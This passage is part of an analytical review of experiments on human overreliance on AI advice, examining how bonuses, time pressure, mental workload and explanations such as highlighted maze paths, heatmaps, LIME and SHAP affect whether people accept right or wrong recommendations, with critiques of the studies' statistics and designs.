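Suppose someone values a right answer at 20 cents, apart from the bonus. Checking is then worth 4.2 cents at the low bonus and 14 cents at the high one. With the first pair of costs, 2 cents with the path and 15 cents without it, this person checks only when the path is shown, whatever the bonus, so the interaction disappears. With the second pair, 0.1 and 5 cents, the bonus still matters only without the path. So an experimenter who knows only the size of the bonus may predict the wrong pattern.

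The second case seems more likely because the rate of checking is high even without a bonus. If overreliance with the path is already down to 27%, a bonus can reduce it by at most 27 percentage points, compared with 67 points without the path. This conclusion is tentative because the comparison between Studies 1 and 4 pointed weakly the other way.

The worked cases also assume that checking is equally effective with and without the path. Without it, checking a hard maze means solving it, and people make mistakes. In the pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time across all three sizes. Replacing advice that is right 80% of the time with answers of that accuracy would add only 3.5 percentage points, worth 1.75 cents when 50 cents are at stake. A good explanation may therefore make checking more rewarding as well as easier. This favours the first case, in which a bonus does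 little without an explanation.

Some people also mind effort less than others do, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire on "need for cognition", meaning how much a person likes demanding thought. In an exploratory analysis of medium mazes, the highlighted path made less difference to people who scored high, as one would expect if they were willing to check anyway. The researchers had predicted a similar interaction for hard mazes but did not find one (0.35, with an interval from −0.76 to 1.49).

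In the inequality, a time limit raises the burden of checking, not the stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time for explanations of predictions about individual patients. The clinicians asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation, which they could consider once rather than for every patient.

If checking the advice takes more effort than it is worth, it is sensible to accept it, even though some of it will be wrong. So overreliance in the statistical sense need not be a mistake by the person. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that the usual incentives lead even perfectly rational, fully informed people to overrely. It proposes paying people for deciding independently, rather than training them or improving the explanations.

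### The price of a highlighted path

Study 5 was an attempt to measure how much people value an explanation. Its 76 participants chose between doing a maze without an explanation for 100 credits and doing it with one for fewer credits, starting at 50. The next offer was meant to rise if they turned the explanation down and fall if they took it. After five choices, the gap between 100 credits and the final offer served as the measure of how much they valued the explanation.

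People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones (interval 5 to 29). In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a written one (interval 10 to 28). Based on coefficients in the workshop paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues, they gave up about 25 credits for the highlighted path and 7 for the written one in medium mazes, or 2.5 cents and 0.7 cents at 10 cents per 100 credits.

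These prices fit the account, because people paid more for the explanations that should save more effort. But the prices don't measure effort alone. Participants earned the credits for right answers, so a path that makes success more likely is worth paying for even if it saves no work. Someone who expects to be right 90% of the time with the path and 70% without it would earn about 70 credits on average from either an offer of 78 with the path or 100 without it, so the gain in accuracy alone could produce a price of 22 credits.

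The paper's description of the study is also inconsistent. It sometimes describes the harder option as working with unexplained advice and sometimes as working alone. In the second case, the price would cover the advice as well as the explanation. The printed formula for updating the offer does not match the text. If a person takes the explanation twice in a row, the formula lowers the offer from 50 to 25 and then raises it to 37.5. That may be a misprint, but it is safer to rely on the order of the prices than on their exact amounts.

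Even an exact price would not settle how bonuses and explanations interact. It would show how much the path saves, but the interaction depends on the cost before and after that saving. With the bonuses from Study 4, a saving of 2.5 cents has three possible consequences:

| Cost without path | Cost with path | When the bonus matters |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 cents | 9 cents | Only with the path |
| 4 cents | 1.5 cents | With and without the path |
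| 2.55 cents | 0.05 cents | Only without the path |

To test the account properly, an experimenter would need to estimate both costs, predict the direction of the interaction, and then vary the bonus. Otherwise, they could fit almost any pattern afterwards by choosing suitable costs.

### Beyond the maze

Before the maze task, the researchers ran two preregistered studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text and the explanation highlighted the answer in the passage. The expected effects did not appear large, so the researchers stopped early and did not report the values. They suspected that five paragraphs were hardly more work than one, because people could skim for keywords. Among people who had the long text and no explanation, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other mentioned skimming, scanning or searching.

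That diagnosis is plausible and fits the account, but the researchers reached it after seeing the data. They then chose a task in which they could make the work much harder and the explanation much easier to check. The maze results are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance under those conditions, but weaker evidence of how often those conditions occur. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) accepts that the account can explain why explanations sometimes fail to help, but cautions against generalising it to all explained AI advice.

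Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found a result in the opposite direction in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, where explanations based on features of the case reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. This is consistent with the inequality if such explanations only help people who already know something about the answer. On a hard decision people lack that knowledge, so the accuracy gain from checking the explanation is close to zero and no realistic bonus would make checking worthwhile.

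## Explained advice under time pressure and heavy workload

If people check advice only when checking is worth the effort, time pressure should make them check less and accept more. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested this with logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. A visible countdown led people to accept more bad advice when the advice appeared together with the puzzle. The advice always came with an explanation, so the experiments show how people use explained advice in a hurry, but not how the explanation affects that use.

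### Medicines for aliens

Each puzzle gave a sick alien's symptoms and a treatment plan, a set of rules that applied only to that alien. Some rules led from symptoms to a medicine, and others led to an intermediate symptom that could then be used in the remaining rules. Participants had to choose one medicine.

One alien, for example, is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and has a migraine and brain fog. Under one rule, brain fog leads to low blood pressure. Under another, tranquilizers treat the combination of migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. The AI recommends tranquilizers and gives low blood pressure as the reason, which a participant can check in two steps. But the rules also allow vitamins. Tranquilizers are better because they use four of the observed symptoms and vitamins use only three, but the explanation leaves out this comparison. A participant has to work through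 the alternatives to find out whether a permitted medicine is also the best one.

The researchers scripted the AI's advice, which was the best medicine 60% of the time, a permitted but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. These answers scored 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively, so the AI alone averaged 0.70. Overreliance meant giving the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or second-best. This is broader than the usual definition because it includes accepting a second-best medicine that would have helped the alien.

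One group worked without the AI. An AI-first group saw the recommendation and its explanation along with the puzzle, and a human-first group saw them only after giving a first answer. A mixed group got one of these three arrangements at random for each puzzle.

In the timed condition, one clock counted down the session and another showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien, turning red when the time ran out. The human-first group then had a suggested 20 seconds to reconsider. People could exceed these limits without penalty. Untimed participants saw no clocks, but they also had to treat as many aliens as they could in a fixed session, so they too had reason to hurry. Everyone who finished earned $7, and the best performer in each condition earned another $3.

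### Twenty minutes with or without a clock

The clearest results come from the second of two experiments, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks throughout or without them:

| Group | Accuracy, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI-first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Human-first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
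| Mixed | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

In the AI-first group, the timer raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). Swaroop and colleagues had predicted this rise, partly because they thought hurried people would anchor on a recommendation shown first and have no time to adjust their judgment.

They also concluded that the timer affects different kinds of assistance differently, because the three groups with AI differed significantly in overreliance with the timer but not without it. That doesn't establish an interaction, since the two results could fall just on either side of the threshold for significance. The printed averages and standard errors allow a more direct estimate. The timer's effect was 10 points larger in the AI-first group than in the human-first group (18 against 8), but that difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. The difference between the AI-first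 group and the mixed group, where overreliance fell by 6 points, is clearer, at about 2.5 standard errors. So there is good evidence that time pressure increases overreliance on explained advice when the advice is shown first, but only weak evidence that asking people for their own answer first protects them from this.

Without a timer, the mixed group overrelied more on AI-first advice than people who always received it (p = 0.001), a pattern earlier researchers had called the scarcity effect. With the timer, the difference disappeared. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that time pressure had already raised overreliance and that scarcity did not raise it further.

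The gain in speed may have justified the overreliance. At 76 seconds per puzzle, an untimed person in the AI-first group would treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes and earn roughly 12 points. At 41 seconds, a timed person in that group would treat about 29 and earn roughly 22 points. A timed person in the human-first group would earn about 17 points, with less overreliance. A hospital with a long queue and mild illnesses might prefer the 22 points, but one where a wrong medicine does lasting harm might not. The point totals don't reflect such harm, because a wrong medicine scored zero rather than a negative number.

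Participants weren't simply maximising points, though. Someone who accepted every recommendation within a few seconds would have had an accuracy of 0.70 and treated far more aliens than anyone working at these speeds. The researchers also removed people who answered at least three puzzles in under three seconds each, which would exclude the most extreme overreliers. They removed only 12 people for this or for getting distracted, so the exclusions probably had little effect on the averages.

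The timer reduced accuracy by 15 points among people without the AI and by 3 points in the AI-first group. Explained advice may be most useful when time is short, even though people use it less critically. But the difference between the two drops is about 1.7 standard errors, and in the first experiment, accuracy without the AI did not fall under the timer.

### Habits formed under the timer

The first experiment had the same four groups and 159 participants, but each person worked through four five-minute blocks, with the timer present in alternate blocks. Overreliance was only 5 or 6 percentage points higher with the timer in each of the three groups with AI. In the AI-first group, it rose from 51% to 56% (p = 0.13).

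The effect was probably small because people kept their timed habits when the clocks disappeared. Participants who began without a timer were slower in that first block than in their next untimed block, after they had experienced the timer. Practice could explain this as well, since people speed up at puzzles anyway. But comparing the AI-first groups in the two experiments makes practice an unlikely explanation for all of it:

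| AI-first group | Timer alternated for each person | Separate timed and untimed people |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per puzzle, no timer | 48 | 76 |
| Seconds per puzzle, timer | 39 | 41 |
| Overreliance, no timer | 51% | 41% |
| Overreliance, timer | 56% | 59% |

The timed figures are nearly the same in both experiments, but the untimed figures differ. People who never saw a clock took 28 seconds longer per puzzle than people who had clocks in half their blocks, although both groups practised for 20 minutes in total. If the five-minute blocks had encouraged quick answers in some other way, the timed figures should differ between the experiments too.

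Swaroop and colleagues found another sign of carryover in how consistent people's overreliance was. A person's overreliance in the first block predicted whether they would be in the more or less overreliant half for the rest of the session, but only when that block was timed. The untimed comparison had 41 people and the timed one 59, so the untimed comparison's lower statistical power could explain some of the difference.

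Carryover matters when interpreting any study that gives the same people both levels of pressure. Here, alternating the timer shrank the effect from 18 points to 5. The maze study that switched each person between payments of 1 cent and 50 cents has the same weakness, although nobody has tested whether habits formed when working for money last as long as those formed under time pressure.

### Hurried people who still check

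Neither experiment included a group that received a recommendation without its explanation. The human-first and AI-first groups saw the same explanation at different moments, so comparing them tests the timing of explained advice. Swaroop and colleagues list a recommendation-only condition as future work and note that their explanation was unusually easy to verify. Without that condition, the 18-point rise could mean that hurried people ignored the explanation, found it reassuring, or used it and would have done worse without it.

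A follow-up, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), gives some indication of which is likelier, though it was designed for another purpose. All participants worked under the timer, and the paper reports acceptance of second-best and wrong advice separately. In the first experiment, with 147 people, the less overreliant half later accepted about 58% of second-best recommendations but only 22% of wrong ones. We would expect this if they checked that the recommended medicine fitted the rules and then stopped looking for a better one.

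The same habit might account for much of the rise in the earlier experiment. Advice was wrong or second-best on 40% of puzzles, so an 18-point rise in overreliance affects about 7% of all puzzles. Accuracy would fall by 3.6 points if people accepted second-best medicines where they would otherwise have found the best one, and by 7.2 points if they accepted wrong medicines instead. The actual fall was 3 points, which fits accepting second-best medicines better. But hurried people may also have accepted more of the best recommendations, which would offset some of the loss in accuracy.

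Under time pressure, people may still check advice, but settle for what they can check quickly, which in this study was whether a medicine was permitted. An explanation of why tranquilizers are better than vitamins might have been more useful to participants than one that only supported tranquilizers. But it might not have helped, because participants could check a medicine against the rules without reading the explanation.

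### Fitting the advice to the person

The follow-up was mainly meant to adapt the advice to people who overrely on it. In the 2024 experiments, a person's overreliance in the first half of the session predicted it in the second half, with and without the timer. In an exploratory analysis, overreliers under the timer seemed to do better on hard puzzles when they had to answer before seeing the advice (70% accuracy) than when they saw it first (55%).

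To identify overreliers early, the researchers used probes, puzzles on which they deliberately showed wrong advice. After two probes, they could correctly sort 92% of people into the more overreliant or less overreliant half of the group. This figure may overstate the probes' accuracy, because the paper defines the two halves by overreliance across the first half of the session, which appears to include the probes themselves.

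The second experiment sorted 526 people by two probes and then gave them one of four policies for the rest of the session. The policy designed for overreliers showed the recommendation first when the AI was certain and withheld it when the AI was uncertain. The policy designed for everyone else gave advice on every puzzle. It showed the advice first, except on easy puzzles where the AI was certain, when people had to give their own answer before seeing it. These are the resulting accuracies, minus the accuracy of the AI:

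| Policy | Overreliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for the person's own group | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Designed for the other group | −0.03 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Always AI-first | −0.03 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Random mixture | −0.10 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

Overreliers did better with personalised assistance than with each alternative, but there was no significant gain across all participants. The researchers treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong, which protected overreliers from ever seeing a wrong recommendation. A real system would not know when its advice was wrong, and with imperfect estimates of uncertainty, the benefit would be smaller.

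The type of assistance people saw early on may also have shaped how they used it later. In the first experiment, everyone had ten minutes of mixed assistance before the policy changed, and the less overreliant people seem to have learned to check it. In the second, the policy changed after about six minutes. Less overreliant people whose assistance then became personalised accepted 41% of wrong recommendations, compared with 18% for those who kept the random mixture. This comparison is exploratory, and the policies differed in other ways besides when they started. But it suggests that carryover affects more than speed, and that people may settle early into verifying, following or ignoring advice.

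In the first experiment, overreliers reported feeling less pressure and putting in less effort than the other participants, even though everyone had the same time limits. This complicates the idea that feeling pressed makes people rely on advice. The difference in felt pressure was weaker in the second experiment (p = 0.14). Participants answered these questions after the task, so accepting advice may have relieved the pressure. Alternatively, people who cared little about the task may have both relied more and worried less. In either case, a questionnaire about felt pressure would be a poor way to identify overreliers.

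### Too little time to look, or too little to reconsider

The AI-first group had 60 seconds for the whole decision, but the human-first group had one time limit before the advice and another after it. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) varied these two limits separately and always asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice.

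Giving people less time to look at the problem increased reliance on AI advice in some tasks but not in others. Giving them less time to reconsider usually lowered reliance. Participants who had more time to make the final decision were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion, although they tended to keep their first answer.

This seems to contradict the rise in overreliance on advice shown first, but both results may occur because people who run out of time keep the answer they already have. That answer is often the AI's if its recommendation is on the screen from the start, and their own if they committed to one before seeing the advice. A time limit would then increase acceptance in an AI-first procedure and reduce switching in a human-first one, without changing what people think of the AI. Less switching would not mean better reliance, because people who keep their first answer regardless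 of the advice reject correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

Too little time at the start could make people rely on the AI either more or less. A weaker first answer gives them a reason to defer to the AI, but if they have understood little of the problem, they may also be unable to see why the AI is right. This would be consistent with an effect that varies between tasks. Neither experiment tested this interpretation or the one about default answers.

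Swaroop and colleagues did not separate the phases. Overreliance in their human-first group rose by 8 points, about 1.2 standard errors, which could be due to chance or a mixture of opposing effects. Pathologists in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) also relied slightly more on AI advice when short of time. In the timed hotel reviews, people answer before seeing the advice, so the effect of the time limit may depend on how much of the 30 seconds remains when the advice appears.

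### Heatmaps on noisy pictures

For *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) ran a small laboratory experiment in which they asked 34 people to recognise objects in noisy pictures, with and without an explanation. The researchers used EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, to measure how hard the participants were working.

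Each participant judged 240 pictures, choosing between four labels. They had six seconds to give a first answer, then saw the picture again with the AI's label and had another six seconds to give a final answer. In one half of the session, the picture also had a heatmap when it was shown again, a coloured layer marking the regions that most influenced the AI's answer. Some participants did the heatmap half first and others did it second. The AI was right on 80% of the pictures.

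The researchers chose equal numbers of easy, medium and hard pictures, based on the noise in each picture and how well earlier online workers had done on it. They estimated workload from each person's brain waves rather than from these labels, because a picture that is hard for one person may be easy for another. Demanding tasks tend to increase theta waves at the front of the head and reduce alpha waves further back. An algorithm used the ratio between the two during the first answer to sort each person's pictures into high and low workload. The result matched the easy and hard labels 79% of the time.

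Workload in this sense makes it harder to do well, so it counts as performance pressure under the broad definition. But the workload came from the pictures themselves, and a high-workload picture is usually one the person can't recognise, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mental strain from that of having little idea of the answer. A timer, by contrast, can put someone under pressure on a problem they could otherwise solve.

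| | Odds ratio for RSR | 95% interval | Odds ratio for RAIR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rather than low workload | 0.101 | 0.026 to 0.210 | 0.787 | 0.547 to 1.103 |
| Interaction of workload and heatmap | 0.491 | 0.162 to 1.372 | 0.908 | 0.485 to 1.688 |

At high workload, the odds of resisting wrong advice were about a tenth of those at low workload. Acceptance of right advice (RAIR) was also slightly lower, if anything. Zhang and colleagues infer that people switched more erratically on hard pictures instead of trusting the AI blindly. At low workload, people with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but at high workload they were less accurate than the AI alone.

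The measure may exaggerate the fall in RSR. With four labels to choose from, a person and the AI can give different wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues counted these cases as overreliance when the person switched to the AI's answer, but left them out when the person kept their own. These cases can therefore lower RSR but never raise it, and they should be more common on pictures that people find hard.

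Heatmaps had no significant effect on RSR, RAIR or accuracy at either level of workload. The paper reports the same figures for the heatmap's main effect on RSR and on RAIR (odds ratio 1.029, p = 0.910). This is almost certainly a copying error, so one of the two results is missing.

The heatmap had no detectable effect on accuracy, and large effects look unlikely in this task. At high workload, the interval for the heatmap's odds ratio runs from 0.965 to 1.355. If accuracy without a heatmap were 70%, that would correspond to anything from a loss of about 1 percentage point to a gain of about 6.

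The interaction estimate for RSR, however, is too imprecise to show that workload leaves the effect of explanations unchanged. In a hypothetical case that matches the odds ratio of about 0.1, people without a heatmap resist wrong advice 91% of the time at low workload and 50% at high workload. If the heatmap makes no difference at low workload, the best estimate of the interaction, 0.491, means that the heatmap lowers RSR at high workload from 50% to 33%. The ends of the interval correspond to 14% and 58%, a loss of 36 points and a gain of 8.

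The results are imprecise because there were few relevant pictures as well as few people. Only 48 of the 240 pictures had wrong advice, 24 with a heatmap and 24 without. If these were split evenly by workload, each person saw about 12 for each of the four combinations of heatmap and workload, and fewer remained after the exclusions. Most participants were men in their twenties, because few women volunteered for a procedure that puts gel in the hair.

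Zhang and colleagues suggest that heatmaps would probably help little at any sample size, because the highlighted region often looks sensible even when the AI's label is wrong, so people can't use it to detect the error. Failing to detect errors was the main problem on hard pictures. A heatmap could still help someone notice an object they had overlooked and so accept correct advice, but RAIR did not increase.

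The estimated interaction is uncertain, but it points in the same direction as Zhang, Buchner and colleagues' finding that explanations reduced overreliance only on easy decisions. In the mazes, by contrast, the benefit was clearest on the hard ones. Difficulty means different things in these tasks. Anyone with enough patience can solve a hard maze, and a highlighted path saves most of the work. A noisy picture may look equally like a bottle and a vase, and neither more effort nor a heatmap will show which it is.

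## Spotting fake hotel reviews: the 2024 experiments

Haduong and Smith studied the effects of money and explanations on one task, judging whether hotel reviews are fake. The first version of their paper, *Raising the Stakes: Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, appeared in October 2024. In its Experiment 1 participants saw only the AI's answer, and in Experiment 2 they also saw highlighted words. High stakes seemed to help people accept correct advice in the first experiment but not in the second. Haduong and Smith concluded that the highlighting was too persuasive, but the results give that conclusion little support. The 50-cent bonus, the 30-second limit and the ChatGPT explanations are from the 2025 version, which no longer concludes that pressure improves decisions.

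### Reviews that people can barely judge

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) collected the reviews for *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They took 400 five-star reviews of 20 Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor, then paid online workers a dollar each to write 400 fake ones, asking them to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department.

Three student volunteers judged 160 of these reviews. They were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time, and only the best did reliably better than chance. They also hardly agreed with each other, so the text may contain few clues even for a careful reader. All three tended to judge reviews genuine, and one called fewer than 12% of them deceptive.

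A tendency like that affects which decisions count towards RAIR and RSR. Suppose a person calls three quarters of reviews genuine, whether or not they are, and the AI calls half of them genuine. The AI will then call the review deceptive in three quarters of their disagreements. Both measures would therefore mostly reflect how readily people believe that a review is fake.

Software does much better than people on these reviews. Ott and colleagues built a classifier that was right nearly 90% of the time, and Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, used one that was right 86% of the time. But Haduong and Smith chose their reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong on half of them, which made following all of it no more accurate than tossing a coin. To benefit from the AI, participants had to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

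If first answers and advice are each right about half the time, roughly a quarter of decisions are eligible for RAIR and another quarter for RSR. As long as people keep the answers that the AI confirms,

change in accuracy ≈ ¼ × RAIR − ¼ × (1 − RSR) = ¼ × (RAIR + RSR − 1).

So a person who switches equally often for right and wrong advice does not become more accurate. Final accuracy was 48–49% throughout both experiments, which gives no sign that participants could tell good advice from bad. In such a task, a higher RAIR can easily come with a lower RSR.

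### Fixed pay, high stakes and low stakes

In each experiment, one group got fixed pay and another was paid by performance. The performance group did a high-stakes block and a low-stakes block, each with eight reviews. In the high-stakes block, people started with $2 and lost 80 cents for every wrong answer. In the low-stakes block, they started with $1 and lost 10 cents for each one.

Haduong and Smith threatened people with losing money because earlier research had found that losses create more pressure than equivalent gains. In the end they paid everyone the same $5 bonus, so only the expectation of losing money could have changed anyone's answers.

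| | Experiment 1: prediction only | Experiment 2: highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 85 | 76 |
| RAIR, high stakes compared with fixed pay | Higher (p = .008) | No significant difference |
| RSR under low stakes | Lower (p = .013) | Lower (p = .009) |
| Final accuracy | 48–49% | 48–49% |

Haduong and Smith took the loss of the RAIR gain, together with the lower RSR among people paid by performance, as a sign that LIME's coloured words had made the advice too convincing. (The captions of one of their charts swap overreliance and underreliance.)

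### Did the highlighting change anything?

The highlighting can't explain the fall in RSR under low stakes, because RSR also fell under low stakes in Experiment 1, where nobody saw highlighting. The two experiments had nearly the same p-values and sample sizes, which suggests that the falls were of similar size.

The RAIR result changed from significant to not significant, but that is weak evidence of a real difference between the experiments. With 85 people, a p-value of .008 puts the gain about 2.65 standard errors from zero. Even if the gain in Experiment 2 were exactly zero, the two experiments would differ by only about 1.8 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The difference would have been clear only if high stakes had lowered RAIR in Experiment 2.

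The idea of too much persuasion also fits the RAIR result poorly. If the highlighting made people more willing to accept advice, they should have accepted more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Highlighting may have already raised RAIR under fixed pay, leaving less for high stakes to add, but then people who saw it should have accepted more advice overall. Haduong and Smith found no effect of explanation when they pooled the two experiments in a regression, a model that estimates how much each factor contributes to the result.

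That regression can't settle the matter either, because it has no interaction term. It has the form

result = constant + effect of pressure + effect of explanation,

with a single effect of pressure for people who saw highlighting and people who didn't. The model therefore assumes that highlighting leaves the effect of pressure unchanged, which is the very thing in dispute. It could also miss an effect of highlighting that was positive at one level of pressure and negative at another, since the two would partly cancel out.

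Even with an interaction term, the comparison would be between two separate experiments. Participants were not randomly assigned to see the highlighting, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Experiment 2 also added a yellow alert about the loss to the screen. If people behaved differently under high stakes in Experiment 2, the cause could have been the highlighting, the alert or differences between the participants.

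### An effect size that does not fit its p-value

Haduong and Smith report an effect size of .023 for the RAIR gain in Experiment 1. On the usual scale for such comparisons, *r*, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum, that is tiny. For comparison, *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a separate experiment with a nearly identical title, found more overreliance under raised stakes among 52 people (*r* = .27).

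The .023 is also hard to square with the p-value. For a comparison of this kind, *r* is approximately the number of standard errors from zero divided by the square root of the number of people:

*r* ≈ *z* ÷ √*N*

With 85 people, an *r* of .023 gives a *z* of about 0.2 and a p-value above .8. A p-value of .008 would require an *r* of about .29. So either the effect size or the p-value is probably wrong, unless they come from different calculations. If the effect size is right, Experiment 1 had practically no RAIR gain that highlighting could have removed.

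If the p-value is right, the gain in RAIR was respectable, perhaps 20 percentage points, given an *r* of .29 and only about two eligible cases per person in a block. That would add about 5 points to accuracy, unless RSR also fell. Measured accuracy shows no such rise, but with 40 people judging eight reviews each, its margin of error is about 5 points either way.

### Three quarters of the submissions rejected

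Haduong and Smith rejected about 75% of submissions, leaving 161 of roughly 640 people in the analysis. Strict screening is understandable for this task. When Ott and colleagues first tried paid online workers as judges, some seemed to answer at random, presumably to earn more per hour, so the team switched to unpaid students.

The attention check came partway through the task, after people had begun working under their payment scheme. The threat of a loss might keep some careless people attentive enough to pass, or make others give up. The groups that remained could therefore differ in more than how they were paid.

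Someone who clicks at random both times will have a RAIR and an RSR of 0.5 on average. Suppose, as an invented example, that attentive people switch in 30% of disagreements, whether or not the advice is right, which gives them a RAIR of 0.3 and an RSR of 0.7. If random clickers made up 30% of one group and 10% of the other, the first group's RAIR would be 0.04 higher and its RSR 0.04 lower, even though attentive people behaved the same way in both groups. A bias of this kind could matter when the effects are small.

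### The emptied pot

The payment scheme also has a problem: after three wrong answers in the high-stakes block, participants have no more money to lose. The first two cost $1.60, and the third uses up the remaining 40 cents. The low-stakes pot never runs out, because even eight mistakes cost only 80 cents of the dollar.

The table shows what happens to someone who is right 48% of the time, if a mistake on one review makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely:

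| Wrong answers out of 8 | Probability | Left of the $2 | Left of the $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| 1 | 2.4% | $1.20 | $0.90 |
| 2 | 9.3% | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| 3 or more | 88% | $0 | $0.20 to $0.70 |

About 88% of such people would empty the high-stakes pot, and just over half would do so by the fifth review. On average they would keep 7 cents of the $2, compared with 58 cents of the $1.

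What matters for effort is how much a wrong answer costs compared with a right one. In the low-stakes block it is always 10 cents. In the high-stakes block it depends on the person's other mistakes. With none or one among the other seven reviews, a wrong answer costs 80 cents. With two it costs 40 cents, and with three or more it costs nothing. Weighting these amounts by their probabilities gives the average cost:

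| Accuracy | Average cost of a wrong answer, high stakes | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 75% | 48 cents | 10 cents |
| 90% | 73 cents | 10 cents |

At the accuracy people actually achieved, the two blocks had almost exactly the same amount riding on each review.

Participants had no feedback, so they couldn't know when their pot was empty. Few probably worked out the odds, and a threat to take away 80 cents may feel serious regardless of the odds. Someone who expected to be right 75% of the time would also have had good reason to treat the high-stakes block as more important. But someone who realised that judging the reviews was close to guesswork might have decided after five or six that the money was probably gone. That person would have had less reason to keep trying in the high-stakes block than in the low-stakes one.

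The same arithmetic complicates the comparison between the experiments. If highlighting words in colour made people more confident in their answers, rightly or wrongly, they would also have thought they had more left to lose. The highlighting could then have changed the pressure as well as the advice, even with identical payments.

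## Experiments that vary pressure or explanation but not both

An experimenter who changes only one factor can put more people in each condition and so measure that factor's effect more precisely. The experiments below can't show how pressure and explanations combine, but they give reasons to expect the two to interact, and some formally test for interactions involving related factors.

### Highlighted words with pay held constant

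Schemmer and colleagues gave 199 people 16 hotel reviews each, from the same collection that Haduong and Smith used. They randomly assigned 100 people to see only the AI's answer and 99 to also see the words LIME highlighted. Everyone answered before and after seeing the advice and earned 12 cents for each right answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

| | Prediction only | Highlighting | Difference |
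|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR (switched to right advice) | 29.6% | 38.9% | p = .05 |
| RSR (resisted wrong advice) | 71.9% | 69.5% | p = .54 |
| First answers right | 55.5% | 53.9% | Not significant |
| Final answers right | 53.9% | 56.3% | Not significant |

Highlighting raised RAIR by about 9 points, but Haduong and Smith did not reproduce this gain. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people weren't simply relying on the AI more often, because RSR would then have fallen significantly. But their test could easily have missed such a fall. The 95% interval for the change in RSR, calculated from the reported t-value, runs from a drop of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. This narrowly includes a drop of 9 points, which would cancel the gain in RAIR.

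Even if RSR didn't change, the gain in RAIR would raise accuracy only slightly. Without highlighting, people switched slightly more often for right advice (29.6%) than for wrong advice (28.1%), yet their accuracy fell because they started with more right answers than wrong ones and so had more to lose by switching. If first answers were equally accurate whether the advice was right or wrong, about 22% of decisions were eligible for RAIR and 28% for RSR. The switching rates then imply that accuracy fell by about 1.2 points without highlighting and rose by about 0.7 with it, a difference of about 2 points.

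The measured difference was larger: accuracy rose by 2.5 points in the group with highlighting and fell by 1.6 points in the other group (p = .02). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that highlighting improved performance. Part of that difference arose because the highlighting group's first answers were 1.7 points less accurate. Neither group's final answers were significantly more accurate than its first answers, which participants gave without AI advice.

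It is also unclear how highlighting affected confidence. According to the text, people became more confident after advice with an explanation than after advice without one, but in the results table, confidence rose by 0.19 points on the seven-point scale without highlighting and by only 0.06 with it. One must be wrong, which matters because the researchers use the change in confidence to explain part of the gain in RAIR. Their finding about trust doesn't have this problem. Highlighting had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the AI, but those who trusted it more accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong.

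### Explanations and harmful changes of mind

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), asked whether explanations can lead people to abandon right answers. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's answer. Of these, 102 also saw an explanation made with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature of a car contributed to the model's answer. The model was right 98% of the time on ordinary data, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it wrong half the time.

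Matschak and colleagues defined a harmful change as a switch from a right answer to wrong advice, and a helpful change as a switch from a wrong answer to right advice. RSR and RAIR are calculated from the same events, but Matschak and colleagues counted them per person instead of dividing by the number of eligible cases. People averaged 1.0 harmful changes and 0.6 helpful ones, so they ended up with about 0.4 fewer right answers out of 12 after seeing the advice.

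After the task, participants rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning (perceived transparency), how competent they thought it was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, to estimate how these attitudes related to harmful changes:

| Route from perceived transparency to harmful changes | Coefficient |
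|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

According to this model, understanding the AI's reasoning helps people resist wrong advice, but it also makes the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the result. Those effects outweigh the benefit, so people who find the AI more transparent make more harmful changes.

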